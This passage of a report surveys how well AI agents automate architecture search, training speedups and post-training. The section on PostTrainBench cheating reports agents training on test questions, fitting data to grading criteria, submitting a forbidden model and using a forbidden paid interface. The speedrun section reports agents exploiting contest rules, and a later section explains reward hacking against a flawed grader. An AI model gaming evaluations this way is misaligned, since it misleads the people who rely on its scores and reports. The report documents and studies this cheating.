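The results at 1.3 billion parameters are more convincing than those at 150 million, because the team scaled up only one design and so couldn't pick whichever happened to score best at the larger size. But CFDN's advantage in perplexity shrank. Between the two sizes, compute rose about 58-fold and GDN2's loss on WikiText fell by 0.78. At the larger size, CFDN's loss was 0.02 lower than GDN2's. That is 2.5% of the fall, equivalent to using about 58^0.025, or 1.11, times as much compute. The same method gives a multiplier of about 1.04 on LAMBADA. Loss curves flatten as models grow, so the true multipliers may be somewhat higher, but neither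 is close to the gains reported for Primer.

The quick retrieval test used during the agents' search also exaggerated one improvement. CFDN scored 50.0% on it and GDN2 scored 28.9%, but the gap was only four points on the full test.

The team trained every design with the same optimiser settings and did not tune the baselines separately. Those settings followed the GDN2 paper, which probably helps GDN2 more than CFDN. But the ranking of such similar designs can change with the setup. *Linear Attention Architectures* compares four of them at 350 million parameters, and the lowest final loss came from the older Kimi Delta Attention, trained with the Muon optimiser, rather than from GDN2.

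Liu, An and colleagues credit the discovery to how the team was organised. The best design scored 1.04 on their combined measure of improvement, compared with 0.54 in a search without the specialist briefings and 0.56 in one without private notes. Each figure comes from one search, so luck may explain part of the difference.

### Arranging known parts or inventing new ones

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's AIRA-Compose, in which 11 agents spent 24 hours arranging standard building blocks into models with a few million parameters. The team then enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Two of the 14 resulting designs improved accuracy by 2.4% and 3.8% over Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024. According to Scripps AI Enablement's catalogue entry *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, people defined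 the building blocks and the tests, and Meta hadn't released the code or the models when the paper appeared.

Agents may not be necessary for gains of this size. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) describes a search framework that also tests designs at a small scale and enlarges the best ones. Its designs improved average accuracy by up to about 2% over Llama 3.2 and lowered the loss at sizes from 350 million to 8 billion parameters. Pepe and colleagues report that their designs also beat Composer's, so the agents did provide some benefit.

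In AIRA-Design, 20 agents had to write new attention mechanisms. On two tests with long texts, their best designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results. So far, agents seem better at arranging and adjusting known parts than at inventing a mechanism that outperforms the best human one. CFDN fits this pattern, since the agent that introduced its vector built on a published idea.

The rules of a search can also discourage invention. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent improve an unusual type of image model. The agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, using around 2,400 GPU-hours. A single early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on CIFAR-10, and dozens of later ideas achieved little. Progress resumed around the time the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and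 let it change the code, though they changed several things at once. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the final model was usable but below the state of the art.

Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the agent's caution on their own rule, which kept a change only if it immediately beat the best design so far. This rule prevents an agent from building on a worse design to reach a better one. CFDN's inventors had no such rule, and they arrived at its final step by studying a version that had made two of the three scores worse.

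### Why architecture is a hard target

Small gains are hard to separate from luck, since scores vary with the random seed. Let s be the standard deviation of this variation and d the true difference between two designs. With n runs of each, the standard error of the measured difference is s√(2/n). For d to be at least twice that error, n must be at least 8(s/d)². Each design therefore needs 8 runs if d equals s, and 32 if d is half of s.

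Allen-Zhu, at Meta, warns that noise often dominates architecture comparisons at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the scale of CFDN's final test. One such run takes about 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 520 hours on an H100 at the rate implied by *DataComp-LM*. Training each of ASI-Arch's 106 winners once at this scale would take about 55,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times the total for the whole search. Training each one eight times would take about 440,000 GPU-hours. Allen-Zhu instead proposes training models on artificial tasks that each isolate one ability, such as multi-step reasoning. This makes differences between designs visible with less compute, but developers still need to check that the advantage holds on real text.

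A fair test also requires tuning the training settings for each design, because a learning rate that suits the old architecture may not suit the new one. A search limited to small models may miss changes whose gains grow with scale, as the Transformer's did.

A new design must also run fast on existing chips. Dubach (2026), in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, attributes the Transformer's success to how well its calculations run in parallel. Liu, An and colleagues included speed in their search criteria, rejecting any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2. This rule saves compute, but it also excludes designs that would be fast only after engineers wrote special software for them. A developer that adopts a new architecture may also have to rewrite the software it uses to serve models to customers.

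Some components found by older automated searches are now widely used. Google researchers found the activation function Swish by automated search in 2017, although others had already proposed it. Llama and many other open models use Swish, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models use the squared activation found in Primer's search. It is unclear whether any frontier model uses an architecture designed by a language-model agent, because the leading developers publish few details of their designs. Google has said that its AlphaEvolve agent sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, but this did not change Gemini's architecture.

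## Can AI agents make training itself faster?

AI agents can already speed up training programs, but the gain depends mostly on how much tuning people have done beforehand. On a simple program with plenty of room for improvement, recent models find speedups of fifty times or more. On one that experts have tuned for years, agents have usually cut training time by 1% to 3%. Agents adjust the optimiser, the hyperparameters and their schedules, and the low-level code that runs on the chips. This work suits them well because a test can take only minutes and produces a single number, such as a time in seconds.

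### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Gundlach used to measure past progress, is the best public record of this kind of work. Contestants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on held-out FineWeb text, using eight H100 chips. They may change the architecture, optimiser, settings and code.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, used Claude Code to help classify the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31x. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library for attention. The best-known invention is the Muon optimiser, which the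 developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted.

Progress has continued even though the program is already heavily tuned. By July 2025, contestants had applied at least a dozen techniques, and the record had stood near 3 minutes for months. It then fell by 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

Four of the records up to March 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to a random sample of recent human ones. Nobody outside the teams knows how much the people steered the agents, or how many attempts failed. In June 2026 the company Recursive used AI to lower the record by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post collected in Backlist's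 *@ypwang61*.

### Reproducing known improvements

Carrying out an improvement that people have already found should be easier than discovering one. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 speedrun records into tasks of this kind. The agent received the previous record's program and had to make it faster. In some versions it also received hints about the next record, in the form of pseudocode, a description in words or a short paper. Its score was the share of the human speedup that it recovered:

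(old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time).

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9.5, it would score 25%.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best average, 46%, when given all three kinds of hint. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it wrote faulty code when it tried the more complicated changes. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier programs instead of the human ones, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third.

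All four models in that study date from early 2025. Newer models are hard to test this way because they may have learned the answers in training. METR found signs of this when it gave newer agents an old five-minute record as their starting point.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a simple research loop called autoresearch. He used it on nanochat, his own project for training small chat models:

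1. A person writes the goal and the research strategy in a text file.
2. The agent edits the training program, which has about 630 lines.
3. The program trains a small model for five minutes and measures its loss on held-out text.
4. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it reverts to the previous version.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes over two days, of which about 20 helped. Karpathy then applied those changes to a larger model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) explains that the search used a 12-layer model and the final test used a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. A second round of changes brought it down to 1.65 hours, according to a guide to nanochat by the software company Apidog, for a total reduction of 18%.

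Most of the kept changes were ordinary tuning. Garry's List reproduces the notes from one of Karpathy's charts, which covers 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. The agent halved the batch so that more updates would fit into five minutes, added a short warm-up, lengthened the final stretch in which the learning rate falls, and adjusted several learning rates. It also made more layers attend only to nearby text. Other changes corrected oversights. The agent found that the attention calculation lacked a scaling factor and that one group of parameters had no regularisation (a penalty that keeps parameters from growing too large), according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026).

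The agent used no new methods, but it found savings that an expert had missed, since Karpathy had thought the program was already well tuned. The gain at 24 layers also suggests that the agent hadn't just kept the luckiest of 700 noisy results. These results don't show whether such settings carry over to models thousands of times larger.

### What $10,000 of agent work achieved

In July 2026 METR compared the cost of agents and people on the speedrun. It gave six models up to $10,000 each, including chip costs, to improve the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips for up to five days.

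GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR ran the final programs again. Of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain, based on interviews with two leading contestants and a model's estimates of the work behind other records. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%.

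METR also calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. This was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

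In most of the runs, experiments took 70–90% of the money. METR blames this partly on its own setup, which gave agents constant access to 32 chips and led them to run many wasteful tests. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, often working on a single H100, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. Those acceptable changes accounted for 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the agent found by measuring where time was being spent. Other changes exploited the rules of the contest. One froze part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which saves a little time in a race to exactly 3.28 but would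 be useless in normal training. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would help less with other models.

### Searching for better optimisers

Researchers were using automated search to find optimisers before language-model agents could do such work. In 2023 Google researchers published Lion, which came from an evolutionary search over short programs, starting from the standard optimiser AdamW. Lion keeps a running average, m, of past gradients. If g is the current gradient and η the learning rate, it changes each parameter θ by the rule

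θ ← θ − η × sign(0.9m + 0.1g),

leaving out regularisation. Only the sign matters, so every parameter moves by the same amount, either up or down. Lion stores one running average per parameter where AdamW stores two, which saves memory. In the team's tests, it cut the compute for training some image generators by up to 2.3x, but for language models it was only similar to AdamW or somewhat better.

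People invented Muon, the starting point for most of the agents' work on optimisers. An update to one layer of a model is a matrix, which usually acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Its singular values measure those strengths. Muon brings them all close to 1, so that the layer learns at a similar rate in every direction. It does this by repeating a calculation that, in one version, turns each singular value x into

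2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵.

A value of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and almost exactly 1 after two.

The speedrun has a separate track for optimisers, in which the model and data are fixed and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how a team at the AI company Prime Intellect let agents work on this track for two weeks in spring. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the best result, 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. But the agents could read other contestants' proposals and relied on them heavily, and the team stepped in about 100 times. In one phase, the team accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

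By August the strongest models needed much less help. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models without internet access, in 153 runs that each used eight H200 chips. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. The table gives some results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps | Reduction in steps | Share of gap to human record closed | Experiments | Days |
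|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 1.7% | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 8.3% | 39.4% | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 7.5% | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 11.2% | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 17.1% | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |

These gains are far larger than METR's, but they measure something different. The starting program had more room for improvement, and an optimiser that needs fewer steps may take longer per step. The team also usually ran each model at least three times and continued only the most promising attempt. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

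Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method, but the better models ran better experiments. Weak models abandoned an idea after one bad run or after their own code crashed, while strong ones repeated borderline tests, removed parts that had stopped helping, and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, which a simple loop that keeps or reverts one change at a time would miss. In many runs, the agents discovered that the same program with the same random seed gives slightly different results each time. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect a smaller improvement if it compares the old and new versions on the same seed.

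Fast tests also let agents check whether a theoretical improvement helps in practice. Kimi K3 worked out new coefficients for Muon's calculation that brought the singular values to within 0.1% of 1, while the standard coefficients left them between 0.68 and 1.13. But when the agent trained a model with the new coefficients, the loss was slightly higher than with the standard ones.

Performance also varies with the test. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark from the company Intology. Agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips and recovered less than 10% of the progress that humans had made in five months.

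### Faster code on the chip

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Kernels are a good target for agents, because software can check that a new version gives the right answer and then time it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, improves kernels and other programs through an evolutionary loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that tests and scores each version.
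2. The system picks an earlier version from a database and shows it to a Gemini model, along with other successful versions.
3. The model proposes edits to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. Promising versions go into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing each multiplication into blocks that suit the chip, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 1% cut would save about 40,000 chip-hours in a run the size of Beam's pretraining.

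Meta uses a similar system, KernelEvolve, in its daily operations. According to Clark in *Import AI 439*, an engineer asks for a kernel for a particular chip, several language models write candidates, and automatic tools test them. The system stores successful kernels in a knowledge base and uses it to improve later prompts. Meta says this cuts development from weeks to hours and produces kernels that match or beat hand-written ones. The largest reported speedup, 17x over a standard PyTorch version, was for one normalisation step on Meta's own chip. Meta mainly uses KernelEvolve for the models that choose advertisements, so its gains are weak evidence of how much faster Meta can pretrain a language model.

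### Why a much faster kernel saves so little

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in Gemini's training 1.23 times as fast, which cut total training time by 1%. The speedup reduced the kernel's own running time by 19% (1 − 1/1.23), so the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time. Even eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%.

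The table gives the overall speedup for kernels that take up different shares of the total.

| Share of training time | Kernel 1.23 times as fast | Kernel 17 times as fast | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 1.16 | 3.40 | 4.00 |

An agent therefore has to speed up many parts of a training program to make the whole program much faster. Engineers have also usually worked hardest on the parts that take the most time.

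### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Data Science Dojo, a company that runs training courses, reports a later score of 69.61x for Claude Mythos 5 on what appears to be the same test.

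Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. If the fastest version does the same calculations as the original on the same hardware, a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original used no more than 1/52, or about 2%, of the hardware's peak speed. Large training runs often use 40–50% already, so under the same conditions they could become at most 2 to 2.5 times faster. The practical limit is lower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

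The test also leaves out much of what makes large runs difficult. Prime Intellect notes that it runs on ordinary processors, so the agent doesn't have to coordinate thousands of specialised chips. A person reaches 4x in one working day, but that isn't the most people could achieve, so the model's 52x doesn't make it 13 times as good as a person. The rise from 3x to 52x on an unchanged task is still strong evidence that models have become much better at optimising code.

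Developers can get past the utilisation ceiling by changing the calculation. An H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the speedrun's contestants use 8-bit numbers in the model's output layer. A better optimiser reaches the same loss in fewer steps. But rounding numbers more coarsely or changing the optimiser also affects what the model learns, so a timed run isn't enough to show that either change is safe in a large model.

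## Can AI agents carry out post-training?

AI agents can turn a small pretrained model into a usable specialized model without human help, but developers still get much better results from the same pretrained models. On the main public test, the best reported score for agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 39% in November, compared with 51% for the developers' own versions. Progress is harder to judge in post-training than in training speed, because a test score can rise without the model becoming more useful.

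### What there is to decide

Lambert (2026) lists three main post-training methods in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, preference tuning trains it to favour better answers over worse ones, and reinforcement learning trains it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Whoever runs post-training has to choose the examples, the methods and their order, the reward, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per task. They also have to decide when to stop. These choices depend on one another, as a common reinforcement-learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) shows. The model attempts each task several times, and attempt i gets the weight

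Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where rᵢ is its reward. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The tasks therefore have to suit the model's ability, which is one reason to fine-tune on examples first.

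### PostTrainBench

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents the whole job. Each run pairs one of four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with one of seven benchmarks:

- AIME 2025, competition mathematics;
- GSM8K, school mathematics;
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions;
- HumanEval, short Python functions;
- BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly;
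- ArenaHard, creative writing, graded by a language model;
- HealthBench, medical conversations, also graded by a language model.

The agent gets one H100 chip, ten hours and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It may use any method, but it may not train on test questions, change the evaluation, or submit a model that it didn't fine-tune from the base model. Running all 28 combinations takes up to 280 chip-hours, or about $840 of chip rental.

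The overall score is a weighted average of the benchmark scores. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1/(official score − base score), where the official score comes from the version that the model's developer post-trained for general use. Official models beat base models by 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 on BFCL, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

The table combines the March result for Claude Opus 4.6 with later results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), all averaged over the four base models. It leaves out the two benchmarks that a language model grades, but the overall score includes them.

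| Agent's model | Overall | AIME | BFCL | GPQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | 7.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | 0.6 | 23.6 | 28.0 | 48.2 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.0 | 3.9 | 63.6 | 18.5 | 45.5 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 5.0 | 75.9 | 25.5 | 41.0 | 24.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 23.5 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 3.8 | 56.1 | 30.7 | 56.7 | 48.9 |
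| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | 6.4 | 76.9 | 27.5 | 60.7 | 42.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 11.7 | 9.7 | 25.2 | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 10.8 | 47.1 | 28.4 | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 7.5 | 94.4 | 30.1 | 69.5 | 64.0 |
| None (official models) | 51.1 | 29.2 | 85.0 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 71.5 |

The base scores make the early gains look larger than they were. Base models often give correct answers in the wrong format, which is why they average 8.5% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they scored 18.1 overall without any training. Models trained by Opus 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher, but function calling contributed 5.5 points, so they did slightly worse than the prompted base models on the other six benchmarks combined. Newer agents do better. GPT-5.6 Sol's models score 18 points above the prompted base models, and 11 of those points come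 from benchmarks other than function calling.

Models trained by agents sometimes score higher than the developers' official versions. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was building a general assistant, while the agent had to improve only one score.

### What agents do with ten hours

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. It found public coding examples, filtered out any that resembled the test, and started training on 203,000 of them. The training job needed nearly 15 hours but timed out after almost six. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and replaced a missing file, and the trained model scored 28.7%. A final, slightly larger training job raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's own model usage cost $4.62.

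Almost all the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Many agents stopped early, some after two or three hours. Agents mostly kept their first approach and revised the data and settings. *RSI-Prime* (2026) cites another study in which agents similarly could repair their code and repeat the training but rarely changed strategy after seeing results.

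*TrainExplorer* tries to broaden the search. A planning agent picks candidate methods from a library of over 300 papers, and each later experiment changes only one part of the recipe. With GLM-5.2 as the agent's model, this raised the PostTrainBench score from 31.7 to 39.0, the best in the comparison. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B alone, removing the planning step lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5, and removing the one-change rule lowered it to 34.2.

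### Cheating, and how the researchers found it

Rank and colleagues used another agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex, to look for cheating. It read each run's code and checked whether the run had trained on test data and whether it had used a forbidden model. A run that failed either check received the base model's score.

The judge raised 23 flags for test data in training, across five of the agents added later in the study. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times so the model would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 put test questions into its scripts as "synthetic" examples, and once renamed the functions but kept the logic and the test cases. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's grading criteria and wrote training data to match them. It also submitted Qwen's official model after its own training attempts failed, and acknowledged this in a comment in its script.

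Some violations may have been mistakes. The public copy of BFCL stores its test questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on them. The same agent noted early in another run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid interface, then did so more than four hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

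Opus 4.6 had both the highest score in the March study and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. The team suggests that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with no flags, so the evidence for a trend is weak. The true amount of cheating is also uncertain, because the judge can miss cheating or flag runs that had none. Several agents described what they were doing in code comments, and an agent that left none would be harder to catch.

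### Do agents do better with less freedom?

Many failed runs come from avoidable errors, such as badly formatted data. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents written procedures and scripts for preparing data, training, evaluating, and keeping a log that they use for planning. The agents still choose the data and settings, but they must use one standard training package, try a small run before a full one, and turn to reinforcement learning only when recent results support it.

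Under the usual ten-hour limit, the procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6. GPT-5.4's gain of 3.7 points is hard to distinguish from chance, because its score without the procedures varied by 4.2 points across studies. It scored 23.2 in this study, 20.2 in the original one and 19.0 in *TrainExplorer*.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, go further with a system called SRO:

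1. An agent writes a menu of options: public datasets for each subject, ways to generate more data, the share of each subject in the mix, and training settings.
2. The agent combines options into several complete recipes, using a summary of earlier trials.
3. A statistical model fitted to those trials predicts each recipe's score in every subject, and how uncertain the prediction is. The system picks the recipe that it expects to improve most on the best trade-offs so far.
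4. Fixed software trains and tests that recipe. The result goes into the record, and any newly generated dataset goes onto the menu.

Each run uses one GPU for 10 hours if it targets one benchmark, or 20 hours if it targets six together. In one run on HumanEval, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.4% with the first recipe. Adding rewritten examples raised the score to 55.5%, and adding examples based on the model's mistakes on other problems raised it to 62.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.6%.

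The table shows the average scores for the six-benchmark runs. The plain agent had no added procedures.

| Base model | Agent's model | Plain agent | AutoTrainess | SRO | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.1 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5.4 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 41.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8 | 38.4 | 53.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 | 17.6 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 69.5 |

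SRO's lead over the next-best agent method ranges from 0.2 to 25.7 points. The largest lead arose partly because both rivals scored zero on BFCL. SRO chose its recipes by testing them on half of the questions used for its final score (50 questions for HealthBench), which probably inflates its results a little. Its averages never reached those of the human-made recipes behind the official models, though those recipes used far more compute.

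Most of SRO's benefit seems to come from the menu and the fixed software. Without them, the average fell by 10.8 points for the smaller model and 13.5 for the larger one. Picking random combinations from the menu, instead of asking the agent for proposals, lowered the average by only 1.3 and 3.6 points. In the older architecture searches, too, a well-chosen search space mattered more than the search method.

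### Models as graders and task writers

PostTrainBench provides a ready-made score, but a developer training a general assistant needs a reward that covers many kinds of tasks. Developers first got one by paying people to compare pairs of answers, then training a reward model to predict their choices. In 2022, Anthropic replaced the human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback, in a method called Constitutional AI. A language model judged which of two answers better followed a written principle, and Anthropic used these judgments to train the reward model. Lambert describes current post-training as many rounds in which the model writes new answers and a reward model or a language-model judge scores them. When no program can check an answer, as with medical advice, developers can give the judge a rubric listing what a good answer should contain.

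Models also write the tasks. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, describes an agent that builds practice environments for jobs such as planning a trip:

1. The agent collects data from the web and stores it in a database.
2. It writes tools for querying the database.
3. It writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. If its own solution fails the check, it revises the solution or the checker.
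4. It makes the task harder step by step, adding tools where necessary.

The solution may use only the tools, so it cannot bypass them by reading the database directly. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, because a task it always fails gives no training signal. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks for reinforcement learning.

Researchers have begun to train AI agents to carry out post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates runnable post-training tasks and records agents working on them. These records can then be used to train better agents. Other agents supervise reinforcement learning while it runs. *AutoRL* (2026) describes one that can change a run in progress or resume it from a saved checkpoint, and cites another that stops weak runs early.

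A learned rule can replace the reinforcement-learning formula. In DiscoRL, published in 2025, Google DeepMind trained a network to determine how game-playing agents update themselves after each stretch of play. The team adjusted this network by differentiating through the agents' learning, much as DataRater does for documents. The resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and worked well on games it hadn't been trained on. These tests did not involve language models.

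### What a flawed grader teaches

If a grader has a flaw, reinforcement learning can train the successor to exploit it. The GRPO formula shows why this is worst on hard tasks. Suppose all eight attempts at a task are wrong, but one exploits the flaw and gets a reward of 1. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so that attempt gets a weight of +2.65. In the earlier example, each correct answer got only +1.73. Training therefore reinforces the trick most strongly on tasks the model can't yet do properly, and over many such tasks the model can learn to use it routinely.

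Using a stronger model as the judge reduces some errors, but a successor trained for long enough against any fixed judge may learn to exploit the ones that remain. If the judge and the successor come from the same model family, they may also miss the same errors. Developers can check for these problems by having people, or a grader that played no part in training, score some of the answers. If the training reward rises and the independent score doesn't, the successor is probably learning to exploit the judge's errors.

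Honest training can also raise a benchmark score without making the model more useful. PostTrainBench scores each model only on its target benchmark, so an agent's score doesn't drop if the model gets worse at everything else. Training for several benchmarks at once doesn't fully solve this. SRO's six-benchmark run on Qwen3-1.7B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best average in its group, but the resulting model scored 16.1% on GPQA, which is worse than guessing and less than half the 34.2% the same system reached when GPQA was its only target.

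## Do gains found in small experiments hold at full scale?

Gains found in small experiments often hold in larger ones, but not reliably enough for a developer to skip the larger test. Small experiments are good for identifying poor data and settings, but worse for choosing the best of several good options. They can be almost useless for comparing options by their effect on skills that small models barely have, such as solving mathematics problems.

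The amount of compute automated research needs depends largely on how far developers can trust small tests. Microsoft AI's pretraining run took enough compute for about 280 runs of its 6.1-billion-parameter ladder model, or roughly 450,000 runs of a 150-million-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens. Agents can easily propose thousands of ideas, so if only the larger tests were informative, most of those ideas would never be properly tested.

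### How a winning change can lose

A change can help a small model and harm a large one if its loss starts lower but falls more slowly as compute grows. Here is an invented example, in which x is the training compute in units of 10¹⁹ FLOP:

Old recipe: L = 1.6 + 1.50x^−0.10

New recipe: L = 1.6 + 1.45x^−0.09

| Compute (FLOP) | Old recipe's loss | New recipe's loss | New recipe's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
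| 10¹⁹ | 3.100 | 3.050 | 1.40 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.791 | 2.779 | 1.11 |
| 10²¹ | 2.546 | 2.558 | 0.89 |
| 10²² | 2.352 | 2.379 | 0.70 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.977 | 2.018 | 0.35 |

The curves cross at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer who tested only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would see a 40% gain in efficiency, but at 10²⁵ FLOP the new recipe would waste almost two-thirds of the compute.

The opposite mistake is to reject a change that does little in small experiments but would help much more at scale, as the Transformer and one of AutoData's selection rules did. Testing at a single size can't expose either mistake, but testing at two sizes may. In the table, for example, the multiplier has already fallen from 1.40 to 1.11 by 10²⁰ FLOP, before the curves cross.

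### Ladders and fitted curves

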